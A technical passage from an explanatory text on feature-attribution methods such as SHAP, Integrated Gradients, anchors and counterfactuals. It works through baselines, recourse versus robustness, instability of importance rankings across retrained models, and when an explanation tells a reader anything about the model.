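A baseline close to the input is not always enough. If the baseline is uniform on $(-0.1, 0.1)$, both models average zero over it, and both score zero at 0. Every linear function scores zero when the baseline's mean equals the input, so with a baseline that surrounds the input evenly, the score doesn't show the direction the user wants to know.

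This is a likely drawback of Neighbourhood SHAP, a method from *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) that takes its reference points from near the input instead of the whole population. The paper argues for it over a tangent line because tangents are less stable and assume the model is locally linear. But if the model is locally linear, the method's scores shrink as the reference points surround the input more evenly.

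The other features' baselines matter too. *Regional Explanations* (2026) observes that averaging over all subsets of features tends to make a Shapley value less local. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ with the baseline $(1.9, -3)$, the baseline for $x_1$ is just below its input value. Raising $x_1$ from 1.9 to 2 adds 0.1 to the output when $x_2 = 1$ and subtracts 0.3 when $x_2 = -3$. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of these changes, $-0.1$, even though the output rises with $x_1$ at the input.

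No baseline suits every question. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. A baseline just below the input suits a question about small changes, but explaining why an applicant's score is below average requires the average applicant as the baseline. When only one feature differs from a nearby baseline, that feature's attribution is $f(x) - f(x')$, which anyone with access to the model can compute from two predictions.

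### Scores at more than one input

Enouen and Liu object that the theorem gives the user the scores at only one input. For an additive model, subtracting the scores at two inputs removes the baseline average:

$$\Phi_j(x') - \Phi_j(x) = f_j(x'_j) - f_j(x_j).$$

At $t = 0$, both $f_{\text{up}}$ and $f_{\text{down}}$ have a score of 1. At $t = 0.1$, their scores are 1.1 and 0.9. These changes of 0.1 and $-0.1$ exactly match the changes in the output, so two scores can distinguish models that one score cannot. Enouen and Liu conclude that these tests, which change one feature at a time, do not expose what they see as SHAP's true limitation, its handling of interactions.

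SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved, so when features interact, part of a change in the output goes to the scores of other features. Suppose the features are independent, and raising one of them changes the output by $m$ through that feature's own term and by $i$ through an interaction of $k$ features. The prediction changes by $m + i$, but the feature's score changes by $m + i/k$.

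This is why the score rose while the prediction fell in the earlier example of $x_1 + x_1x_2$, where raising $x_1$ by 1 gives $m = 1$ and $i = -1.5$. For positive $m$, the score and the prediction move in opposite directions whenever $i$ is between $-km$ and $-m$. This range widens as more features take part in the interaction.

Adding up the changes in all the scores solves this problem, since by completeness their total equals the change in the prediction. But computing exact SHAP scores at a second input already requires the model's output there, so anyone who can compute them could get the same number by subtracting one prediction from the other.

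Enouen and Liu's reply is therefore most useful to people who see scores but cannot query the model. If the model is additive, a feature's score depends only on that feature's value, so these people can also learn from someone else's explanation. For example, an applicant could compare their income score with the score of someone who earns slightly more.

How often this works depends on how close real models are to additive. Enouen and Liu trained additive models and ordinary neural networks on the same data:

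| Task | Measure | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| hourly demand for shared bicycles | variation left unexplained | 17.4% | 6.6% |
| type of tree cover in a forest | accuracy | 72.4% | 80.4% |
| bird species in photographs | accuracy | 33.2% | 65.0% |

For the bicycles, much of the gap arises because the effect of the hour of the day differs between working days and weekends. Allowing interactions of up to three features cut the unexplained variation to 6.2%. The gap for birds is much larger. Additive models with better training might narrow it, but a gap this large gives little reason to treat image networks as additive.

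A model may still be nearly additive in a small region. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues study how much a feature's SHAP score varies among inputs in the region that share the same value of that feature. If the average variance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each of the $d$ features, some additive model matches $f$ in the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. For ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. With a hundred features, the same $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that the typical error is at most 1, which is useless if the output is a probability.

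Research papers often don't show how a feature's scores vary with its values. *CLE-SH* (2024), which introduces a software package for analysing SHAP results, surveyed recent medical papers and found that 81.8% had no dependence plot, the standard plot of this relationship. Many researchers used SHAP only to rank features.

### Methods that are not complete and linear

The theorem does not cover methods that break completeness or linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for tracing a language model's outputs to its internal parts and shows that this method breaks both. The method uses the scores only to decide which parts to keep, so adding the same constant to every score makes no difference. The total is therefore arbitrary and cannot be required to equal a change in the output. If there is only one part, its score always stays at its starting value of zero, so linearity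 would force every score to be zero.

The fact that a method falls outside the theorem is not evidence that it works, since randomly generated scores are neither complete nor linear. Developers cannot escape the theorem by altering SHAP scores afterwards. Rescaling the scores so that the largest is 1 breaks completeness, but the theorem covers every rule a user could apply to the original scores, including rules that rescale them first.

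### Was SHAP meant to answer this question?

Some defenders of SHAP, including Enouen and Liu, reject the test itself because they hold that SHAP scores are heights, not slopes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that all attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them, and traces common failures to those assumptions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes a fixed task. Attributions can be informative when the question suits them. In that paper's experiments, which scored a text's influence on a language model's next token, attribution rankings beat random rankings for 91% of targets in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test.

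The defenders are right that the scores in the counterexamples are correct as comparisons with the baseline. The theorem matters only if people use such scores to predict the effect of a change.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, 94% of which used SHAP. Of the 181 studies, 75.4% drew conclusions about direction, for instance that higher values of a feature lead to higher predictions. With SHAP, researchers usually reach this conclusion by comparing scores across many people, a method that the theorem does not cover and that is valid for additive models. But the paper's examples of wording also include the claim that a positive SHAP value indicates a "facilitative effect" on the outcome, which relies on the sign alone.

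Medical researchers have used similar language. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says that a positive attribution means the feature "generally increases the output of the model". Bilodeau and colleagues also cite studies that used SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust for in order to make outcomes fairer. That decision depends on what would happen after the adjustment.

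Early advocates of Shapley values encouraged such readings. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) quotes their promise that the contributions would reflect "any effect the features might have" on the classifier's output. They did not define "effect", but most readers would take it to include what happens when a feature changes. A lender could avoid the confusion by telling an applicant that their income lowered their score compared with the average applicant's, but that this does not show whether earning slightly more would raise the score.

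## Stability across nearby inputs and across retrained models

Two applicants with nearly identical finances would expect nearly identical explanations of their loan decisions. A bank that retrains its model would like the most important features to stay the same. The applicants want explanations to be stable across similar inputs to one model, while the bank wants them to be stable across models. A method can provide either kind of stability without the other, and each can conflict with faithfulness.

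### When good advice has to jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies explanations meant to help people obtain recourse. In the random-guessing theorem, recourse was difficult because the scores left the user unsure which model had produced them. Here the explanation method may use complete knowledge of the model, and its scores only have to indicate a direction of change that achieves recourse.

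Suppose a person with the input $x$ can move to any input $y$ within a distance $\delta$, perhaps with further limits (nobody can become younger). A utility function $u_f(x, y)$ measures what the person gains from the move, and a gain of at least $\tau$ satisfies them. Let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs within reach that would satisfy them. An attribution is *recourse-sensitive* if, wherever $T(x)$ is not empty,

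$$\varphi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

The scores form a vector pointing from $x$ towards an input that would satisfy the person. The vector can have any length, and it can point in any direction if no input within reach would help. An attribution is *robust* if it is continuous in $x$. This is a mild requirement because the scores can still change very steeply, as long as they don't jump.

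**Theorem (recourse against robustness).** For any utility that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the input changes, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse-sensitive and robust.

The theorem assumes that some change in the output would satisfy the person and that keeping the same input would not. It also requires a line segment longer than $\delta$ along which the person can move.

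For example, suppose a lender accepts applicants when $|x| \ge 1$, and applicants can move by at most 1.2. An applicant at 0.5 can reach 1 by moving up 0.5, but reaching $-1$ would take 1.5, so the score at 0.5 must be positive. By the same reasoning, the score at $-0.5$ must be negative. A continuous score must therefore equal zero somewhere between them. An applicant at that point has recourse, because the nearer threshold is at most 1 away, but a score of zero gives no direction to move.

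Fokkema and colleagues prove the general theorem with a similar valley-shaped function, which they lay along a line when there are several features.

Rules that accept both extremes do occur. Fokkema and colleagues describe a website that accepts a profile picture if the average brightness of the person and the background differs enough in either direction, an example based on one author's trouble getting a Dutch rail card. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive score. None of these explanations helped, because making the whole picture darker or lighter does not change the contrast, whereas darkening only the background would have worked.

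In the lending example, the conflict depends on how far applicants can move:

- If they can move less than 1, applicants near zero have no recourse, so the score can pass through zero there.
- If they can move at least 1 but less than 2, no continuous score works.
- If they can move 2 or more, every rejected applicant can reach the upper threshold, so the method can tell everyone to go up.

Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for when a continuous recourse-sensitive score exists for a model with one feature. If nobody is satisfied where they are, it must be possible to split the people with recourse into two groups, one that can succeed by lowering the feature and one that can succeed by raising it, so that neither group borders on the other. A similar condition covers models with several features if each person can change only one of them.

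Every attribution method must fail one of the two requirements on some model. SmoothGrad is continuous, and for $f(x) = x^2$ its score is $2x$. A person at zero who wants to raise the output can do so by moving far enough in either direction, but the score there is zero, which indicates neither. For the function $e^{-x^2}$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives a score of $e^{-x^2} - 1$. This score is negative everywhere except at zero, so people far to the right who follow it will go left, which is the wrong direction if they want to lower the output.

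Counterfactual explanations can change abruptly between nearby inputs. Such an explanation gives the nearest input that would receive the desired decision, so it always provides recourse if any is within reach. But if a model with two features rejects everyone inside a circle, people just to the left and just to the right of the centre get opposite advice, because the nearest points outside the circle are on opposite sides.

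Such a jump seems acceptable if the advice still works. In the lending example, a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant at 0.01 to go up by 0.99 and the applicant at $-0.01$ to go down by 0.99, and both will get the loan if they follow it. Fokkema and colleagues also prioritize recourse, but they warn against dismissing the jumps as rare. The points with more than one nearest accepted input have zero volume, but many people may be close to such a point and have near neighbours who get very different advice.

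### Ways round the conflict

One solution is to give people several options. In the lending example, an explanation could list both directions for applicants between $-0.2$ and 0.2, and only the direction that works for everyone else. The set of options still changes at 0.2, above which applicants can't reach the lower threshold, but going up works on both sides of that point. Fokkema and colleagues only sketch this idea and suggest replacing ordinary continuity with a version for sets.

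Another solution is to give the advice in terms of more abstract features. If $z = |x|$, the lender accepts everyone with $z \ge 1$, and the advice to increase $z$ is correct for every rejected applicant. For the profile picture, the advice would be to increase the contrast. This works only if someone can find features that make the model simple and that people know how to change.

The conflict also disappears if the set of accepted inputs is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fokkema and colleagues prove that counterfactual explanations are then both recourse-sensitive and robust, because each rejected input has a single nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as the rejected input moves. For example, there is no conflict if a lender accepts applicants with $|x| \le 1$. Applicants above 1 should lower $x$, those below $-1$ should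 raise it, and those in between can have a score of zero.

Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so do models that accept a person when a concave score is high enough. A more general theorem covers goals that depend on where a person starts, such as doubling the current output. But Fokkema and colleagues consider these conditions very restrictive, since adding a squared feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back.

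### Robust scores can give bad advice

Robustness is much easier to guarantee when explanations need not provide recourse. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that for methods such as SHAP and Occlusion, the change in the scores is at most proportional to the change in the input. The paper assumes that the model is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. If removed features take fixed values or vary as they do in the whole population, the average output for any set of kept features obeys the same limit. A Shapley value averages differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most $2L$ times the change in the input.

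With conditional averages, Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest size a prediction can have and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes with the values of the kept ones. $M$ is zero for independent features and can be very large if one feature is nearly a linear combination of the others. The corresponding guarantee for gradient-based methods requires the model's slopes to change gradually, but the slopes of ReLU networks can change abruptly. In experiments, Lin and colleagues made removal-based scores more robust by training models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

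These guarantees are compatible with the recourse theorem because they do not require the scores to be useful as advice. For the lender's function $f(x) = |x| - 1$ with a baseline of zero, the SHAP score is $|x|$, which never changes by more than the input does. But the score is 0.5 at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$, so an applicant at $-0.5$ who takes the positive score as advice to increase $x$ will move toward a threshold that is out of reach. Robustness alone is not evidence of quality, since a method that scores every feature zero is perfectly robust.

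### Rankings after retraining

Lin and colleagues also bound how much the scores can differ between two models. With conditional averages, the scores are close if the models' outputs are close on realistic inputs. With fixed or marginal baselines, the outputs must also be close on unrealistic combinations of features, because those methods evaluate the model on such inputs.

The distinction matters for correlated features. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and two training runs produce

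$$f = 1.1x_1 + 0.9x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f' = 0.9x_1 + 1.1x_2.$$

The outputs of $f$ and $f'$ each have a standard deviation of about 2, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so the models make almost the same predictions. Yet by average absolute SHAP score with the marginal baseline, $x_1$ is 22% more important than $x_2$ in $f$, and $x_2$ is 22% more important than $x_1$ in $f'$. With conditional averages instead, the gap is less than 1%, but the order still reverses. A ranking doesn't show the size of the gap, so it can reverse even when the scores barely change.

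Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP score over many inputs. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful:** for each model $f$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
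- **Total:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (Caraker and colleagues say "complete", but this has nothing to do with the completeness rule for scores.)

They also assume that for any two features in a correlated group, some training run makes the first more important and another makes the second more important. They call this the *Rashomon property*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

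**Theorem (ranking under retraining).** If the Rashomon property holds, no ranking is faithful, stable and total.

1. Take two correlated features $j$ and $k$, with $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ in one model and $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$ in another.
2. A total ranking must put one of them above the other, say $j$ above $k$.
3. By stability, $j$ is also above $k$ in the ranking for $f'$.
4. By faithfulness to $f'$, $k$ must be above $j$, which is a contradiction.

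Nearly all of this follows directly from the definitions. If two models order a pair of features differently, one ranking cannot match both. The proof does not need the ranking to be total, because faithfulness to $f$ already puts $j$ above $k$. Allowing ties can avoid the contradiction only if faithfulness is weakened to mean that the ranking never puts two features in the opposite order to the model's scores. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the Lean language. This adds little for an argument this short, but the check did expose two contradictions in the assumptions behind their other results.

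"Faithful" here also means only that the ranking agrees with the scores, so a ranking that follows SHAP scores counts as faithful even if SHAP misrepresents the model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different attributions for two equally good models do not prove that the models work by different mechanisms.

Caraker and colleagues examine when retraining reverses the importance order of two features that play identical roles in the data. Swapping two such features inside a model produces another model with the same expected error and with their importances exchanged. If the training procedure favours neither feature and exact ties never occur, each order has a probability of one half.

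This argument relies on symmetry more than on correlation. If two independent features are equally important, a fresh sample of training data can also tip the order either way. What correlation does is make the features harder to tell apart. In a linear regression with $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two estimated coefficients has a variance of at least

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1 - \rho)},$$

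where $\rho$ is the correlation. At $\rho = 0.98$ this is 50 times as large as for independent features.

The type of model also matters. In gradient boosting, each new decision tree corrects the errors of earlier trees, so if the first tree uses one of two correlated features, less error remains for the other to correct. Caraker and colleagues derive from a simplified model that the first feature should be used $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. This ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but in their simulations it was only between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) supports the mechanism by showing that a single large model, built as one long sequence of trees, had the least reproducible attributions of all the methods it tested. The trees of a random forest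 do not build on one another, so such imbalances tend to average out within one model.

### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosting models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a *flip rate* above 10%, meaning that more than 10% of the models ordered the pair differently from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. Among datasets with at least 20 features, 93% were unstable.

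One unstable pair of features is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, so datasets with many features have more chances to be counted. Caraker and colleagues treat 68% as a lower bound because a test with 20 models can miss a pair whose flip rate is slightly above 10%, but a pair with a lower rate can also exceed 10% by chance. In a check on eight of the datasets, 50% to 75% were unstable, depending on the training settings.

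Their most striking example comes from a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features that describe cell nuclei. Two of the features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. But their average absolute SHAP scores are also close, at 0.940 and 0.901, and both features measure the size of the nuclei, so neither order would mislead a doctor who learned that size was important. The harm is greater if a researcher singles out the perimeter as the key predictor and treats the area as secondary.

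Some of the instability in this dataset came from the experiment's design, which gave each model its own split into training and test data. When every model used the same split, the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 to 102, out of 435. When Caraker and colleagues also stopped the software from sampling rows and columns at random, all 50 models gave the same ranking. Training on different subsets of the rows brought the instability back.

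Two highly correlated features can still have a stable order of importance. In real loan records, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed stable because age was about three times as important.

Neural networks were less stable than gradient boosting on the breast-cancer data, with 87% of pairs flipping more than 10% of the time. To measure how much of this came from the explanation method, Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11% of pairs then flipped that often, and 4% with larger background samples, so most of the instability came from retraining.

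Individual explanations can also change with the choice of model. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants had a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. This matters wherever the law requires lenders to give reasons for a rejection.

### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train about 25 models with different seeds and average each feature's importance over them. If the models are independent, averaging $M$ of them divides the variance of the scores by $M$. Suppose the importances of two features differ by $\Delta$ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models. The probability that the averages come out in the wrong order is then roughly

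$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta \sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To bring this probability down to 5%, $M$ must be at least about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$.

On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced flip rates within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. The perimeter and area of the cell nuclei were much harder to separate:

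| Models averaged | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 5 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% |
| 25 | 29.8% |
| 50 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is not informative because there were only 50 models, so there was only one average of all 50. For this pair $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, and the formula requires roughly 120 models.

If two features are exactly equal in importance, their averages get closer together as the number of models $M$ grows, but they will almost never be identical, and either one remains equally likely to be larger. The ranking becomes stable only with a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and treat the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. With 25 models, the perimeter and the area would score about 0.75 and count as tied.

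*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* refines the method by choosing models that differ in which features they use. The refined method needed about 12 models, compared with 30 for a simpler form of averaging, and spread credit more evenly within groups of correlated features.

Scores averaged across retrained models describe what the training process tends to produce, but a rejected applicant faces one particular model. The difference can be large for the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. Given two nearly identical features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. If each is kept in half of the training runs, their average scores will be equal. But the deployed model may ignore $x_2$ completely, so an applicant who raised $x_2$ because of its average score would gain nothing. For people debugging a deployed model,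 Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about their instability.

A company could also deploy the average of the models. SHAP scores with a marginal baseline are additive, so averaging the models' signed scores for a prediction gives exactly the averaged model's score, and the explanation would describe the model in use. This does not hold for the average absolute scores that Caraker and colleagues use for their rankings, because positive and negative scores from different models can cancel when the models are averaged.

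### Keeping only what good models agree on

Disagreement between models can also produce ties, without any averaging. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, consider all models of a given type whose error on the data is at most $\epsilon$, and keep only the statements about importance that hold in all of them. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs undecided.

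Five neural networks trained on simulated data illustrate the idea. The true function treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically, gives $x_3$ a smaller role and ignores $x_4$. At the input being explained, where all four features are equal, four networks rank $x_2$ above $x_1$. The fifth, which has the second-lowest error, ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$. Averaging the networks gives scores of 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, which wrongly suggests that $x_2$ matters more. The partial order leaves this pair unranked but puts both features above $x_3$, as all five networks do. It omits $x_4$ because the networks disagree about the sign of its score.

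Unlike majority voting, unanimity can never produce a cycle. If three models rank the features as ABC, BCA and CAB, majority voting puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Laberge and colleagues also prove that, if the tolerance $\epsilon$ admits every model in an ensemble, any relation in the partial order also holds in the ranking by averaged scores. The partial order therefore agrees with the average ranking wherever it ranks two features, but it may leave some pairs unranked.

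However, the partial order may contain very little information. Raising $\epsilon$ admits more models, so fewer statements hold for all of them. Checking all the models is also impractical for many model types, though Laberge and colleagues found efficient methods for additive models, kernel regression and random forests.

In a study of house prices, the researchers looked for a tolerance that could rise slightly without overturning the statements that held across all the models. For one of the most expensive houses, the top rating for materials and finish was the most important reason for the high price in every model. Three other features, including the sizes of the garage and the first floor, were important in every model, but their order varied. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the price in the best model, but the partial order left this out because it did not hold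 in some other good models.

That caution becomes a drawback when the question is what one particular model did. Laberge and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Journalists had compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a risk score of 6 to a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences and a score of 3. Laberge and colleagues trained their own models to imitate the tool's scores. In the best one, race contributed to the gap between the two men. Among models whose loss was at most 2% higher, some gave race the opposite effect, but all gave age the largest role.

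This shows that a model can imitate the scores without counting the younger man's race against him. It does not show how COMPAS treated him, as Laberge and colleagues acknowledge, because they had no access to the tool and used 7 features, while COMPAS uses 137. Even with full access, the method would be unsuited to that question, because the partial order would leave race out if a deployed model penalised defendants for their race but equally accurate models did not.

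## When an explanation tells us anything new about the model

People may learn nothing new from an explanation that is stable and faithful. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant and explains the decision by repeating the model's score. The explanation depends on the model, is specific to the applicant and is perfectly accurate, but the applicant already knew the score. Günther and colleagues use this "tautological" explanation to argue that faithfulness is not enough. They ask instead whether an explanation narrows down the possible models.

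Their work began with a conjecture that a model with useful explanations at every input must already be simple. They prove a version of this that applies to classes of models.

### Two sets of models

Suppose the reader knows that the model $f$ belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$, then learns the prediction at $x_0$, and then the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$. Günther and colleagues compare the models that remain possible before and after the explanation:

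$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

(Some methods allow several explanations of one prediction. In that case $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains the models for which the given explanation would also be valid.)

An explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one model. Repeating the prediction does not rule out any, and neither does an explanation that ignores the model, such as one that names the applicant's largest feature or makes up a plausible reason.

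However, ruling out one model is a very weak requirement. A decision tree of depth three is constant within each of its regions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ therefore rules out only trees with a boundary exactly at $x_0$. The explanation is non-trivial, but the reader still does not know what the tree does elsewhere.

Günther and colleagues therefore also require the remaining set to be less complex, and they measure this by *Rademacher complexity*. Draw $n$ random inputs from the data distribution and toss a fair coin for each one to get a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or $-1$. Then pick the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best:

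$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma} \, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i \, g(x_i).$$

If all outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because that function matches coin tosses only by luck. An explanation is *informative* if

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

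Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation of one decision inevitably limits how the model can behave at other inputs, because explanation methods already probe the model there. They are replying to the objection that a loan applicant wants a reason for one decision, not information about the rest of the model. I find the reply convincing for recourse, since an applicant who plans to change something needs to know how the model treats an input other than their own.

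### A line with wiggles

Suppose the reader knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between $-1$ and 1, and that its prediction at 0 is 0. The possible models are then the lines through the origin with slopes in that range. Let the inputs be uniform on $[-1, 1]$. For one random point $t$, the best line has a slope of 1 or $-1$ and contributes $|t|$, so the complexity is the average of $|t|$, which is 0.5. The gradient leaves only one possible line, so the complexity falls to 0.

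Now suppose the model can be any differentiable function that stays within 0.01 of such a line. Two examples are

$$0.5t + 0.005\sin(2000t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5t - 0.005\sin(2000t).$$

Both functions look like the line $0.5t$ on a graph, but their slopes at 0 are 10.5 and $-9.5$. The gradient there describes the wiggle and gives no information about the line. In this class, the complexity is 0.52 both before and after the reader learns the gradient.

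The proof that the gradient is uninformative here works by local surgery:

1. Take any function $g$ that agrees with the prediction, and draw the $n$ random points.
2. With probability 1, none of the points is exactly $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them.
3. Replace $g$ with $f$ near the centre of the ball, keep $g$ outside the ball, and join the two smoothly.
4. The new function has the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$ and the same outputs as $g$ at all $n$ points, so it fits the labels just as well.

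The same proof covers the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between $-1$ and 1. It still works if only the size of the slopes is limited, because a function can switch from one slope to another within an arbitrarily small distance. Ruling out the proof also requires a limit on how fast the slopes change.

Günther and colleagues leave open whether Integrated Gradients might behave differently because its path from the baseline to the input crosses a larger region. But with a single baseline, surgery still works on the class of all differentiable functions. If there are at least two features, random points miss the straight path with probability 1, so we can replace $g$ with $f$ inside a thin tube around the path and leave $g$ unchanged elsewhere.

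The paper's title, which says that informative explanations exist only for simple functions, is a little misleading because the definition of "informative" depends on what the reader knows. If a bank's model is exactly $0.5t$ but the applicant knows only that it is differentiable, the gradient is uninformative, even though the model is very simple. Knowing more can also make an explanation redundant. If the applicant already knows that the model is a line with slope 0.5, the gradient adds no information.

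### Anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to two more kinds of explanation, both for models that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a score.

An *anchor* is a rule that describes a box around the explained input $x_0$, such as "income above 40,000 and age between 30 and 50". Ribeiro and colleagues, who had created LIME, proposed anchors in 2018. The *coverage* of an anchor is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. Its *precision* is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as $x_0$. A *perfect* anchor has 100% precision.

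A *strong counterfactual* is the input nearest to $x_0$ that gets the other decision. It also shows that every input closer to $x_0$ gets the same decision as $x_0$. A *weak counterfactual* is any input that gets the other decision. Practical software produces weak counterfactuals, because it searches for a nearby input and can't guarantee that it has found the nearest.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on the advice. In their later paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with a \$50,000 income and a \$4,000 account balance. The bank refuses the applicant a loan and suggests raising the balance to \$14,000. The applicant plans to save \$5,000 a year and apply again at 34. But if the suggestion is a weak counterfactual, it guarantees a loan only to a 32-year-old with exactly \$14,000 and all other details unchanged. The model might still refuse a 34-year-old,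 or someone with \$15,000.

The table gives the main results. The unrestricted classes contain functions with outputs between $-1$ and 1. For trees of limited depth, the positive results hold once the number of random points $n$ is large enough.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function; any polynomial; a line with wiggles | linear; a function with limited slopes that change at a limited rate; a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
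| SHAP, marginal average | a tree of any depth; a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Imperfect anchor | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | (none of the classes studied) | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth; any continuous function; any differentiable function | a tree of limited depth; an $L$-Lipschitz function, if the reader also learns its score at the counterfactual |
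| Strong counterfactual | (none of the classes studied) | a tree of any depth; any continuous function; any differentiable function |

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative because they fix the decision over a whole region that random points can fall into. A weak counterfactual fixes it at only one point, and a deep tree can easily fit one extra point. But a tree of depth three has only eight leaves. One leaf must fit $x_0$ and another must fit the counterfactual, leaving six for the random points instead of seven. The tree can then no longer produce some labellings that need all seven, so the complexity falls.

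### SHAP on deep trees

The results for gradients are not very surprising, since a gradient depends only on the model's behaviour in an arbitrarily small region. SHAP averages the model's output over much larger parts of the input space, so one might expect it to reveal more.

With the marginal average, the SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend on the model's overall average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. With two continuous features, these inputs form a vertical and a horizontal line through $x_0$, and a random input has zero probability of landing on either line.

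For example, let both features be independent and uniform on $[0, 1]$, and let $x_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$. One tree returns 0 in a cross of width 0.001 centered on the lines $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, 1 in the rest of the left half and $-1$ in the rest of the right half. Another tree returns the negatives of these values. Both trees predict 0 at $x_0$ and give each feature a SHAP score of 0 there, yet they return opposite outputs for 99.8% of inputs.

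The general proof uses the same idea. For any random points with any labels, a deep enough tree can put each point in its own box, too small to touch the lines through $x_0$, and return the right label there. These boxes slightly change the model's average output, so the tree offsets the change by adjusting its output in another region away from the lines. The SHAP scores stay the same, and the complexity is 1 before and after the explanation.

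Günther and colleagues state this result for every tree in the class, but there is an exception when the average output is exactly 1, the highest possible value. The model must then return 1 almost everywhere, because no higher output could offset a box with a lower one. By completeness, the average output can be computed from the prediction and the SHAP scores, so SHAP is extremely informative in this case.

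Their result for additive models is more surprising. Enouen and Liu trust SHAP for these models because each score is just the feature's component minus that component's average. But the scores are still uninformative if the components can be trees of any depth. An applicant may learn that their income contributes 0.2 more than income does on average, but with a deep tree, an income one euro higher could contribute something completely different.

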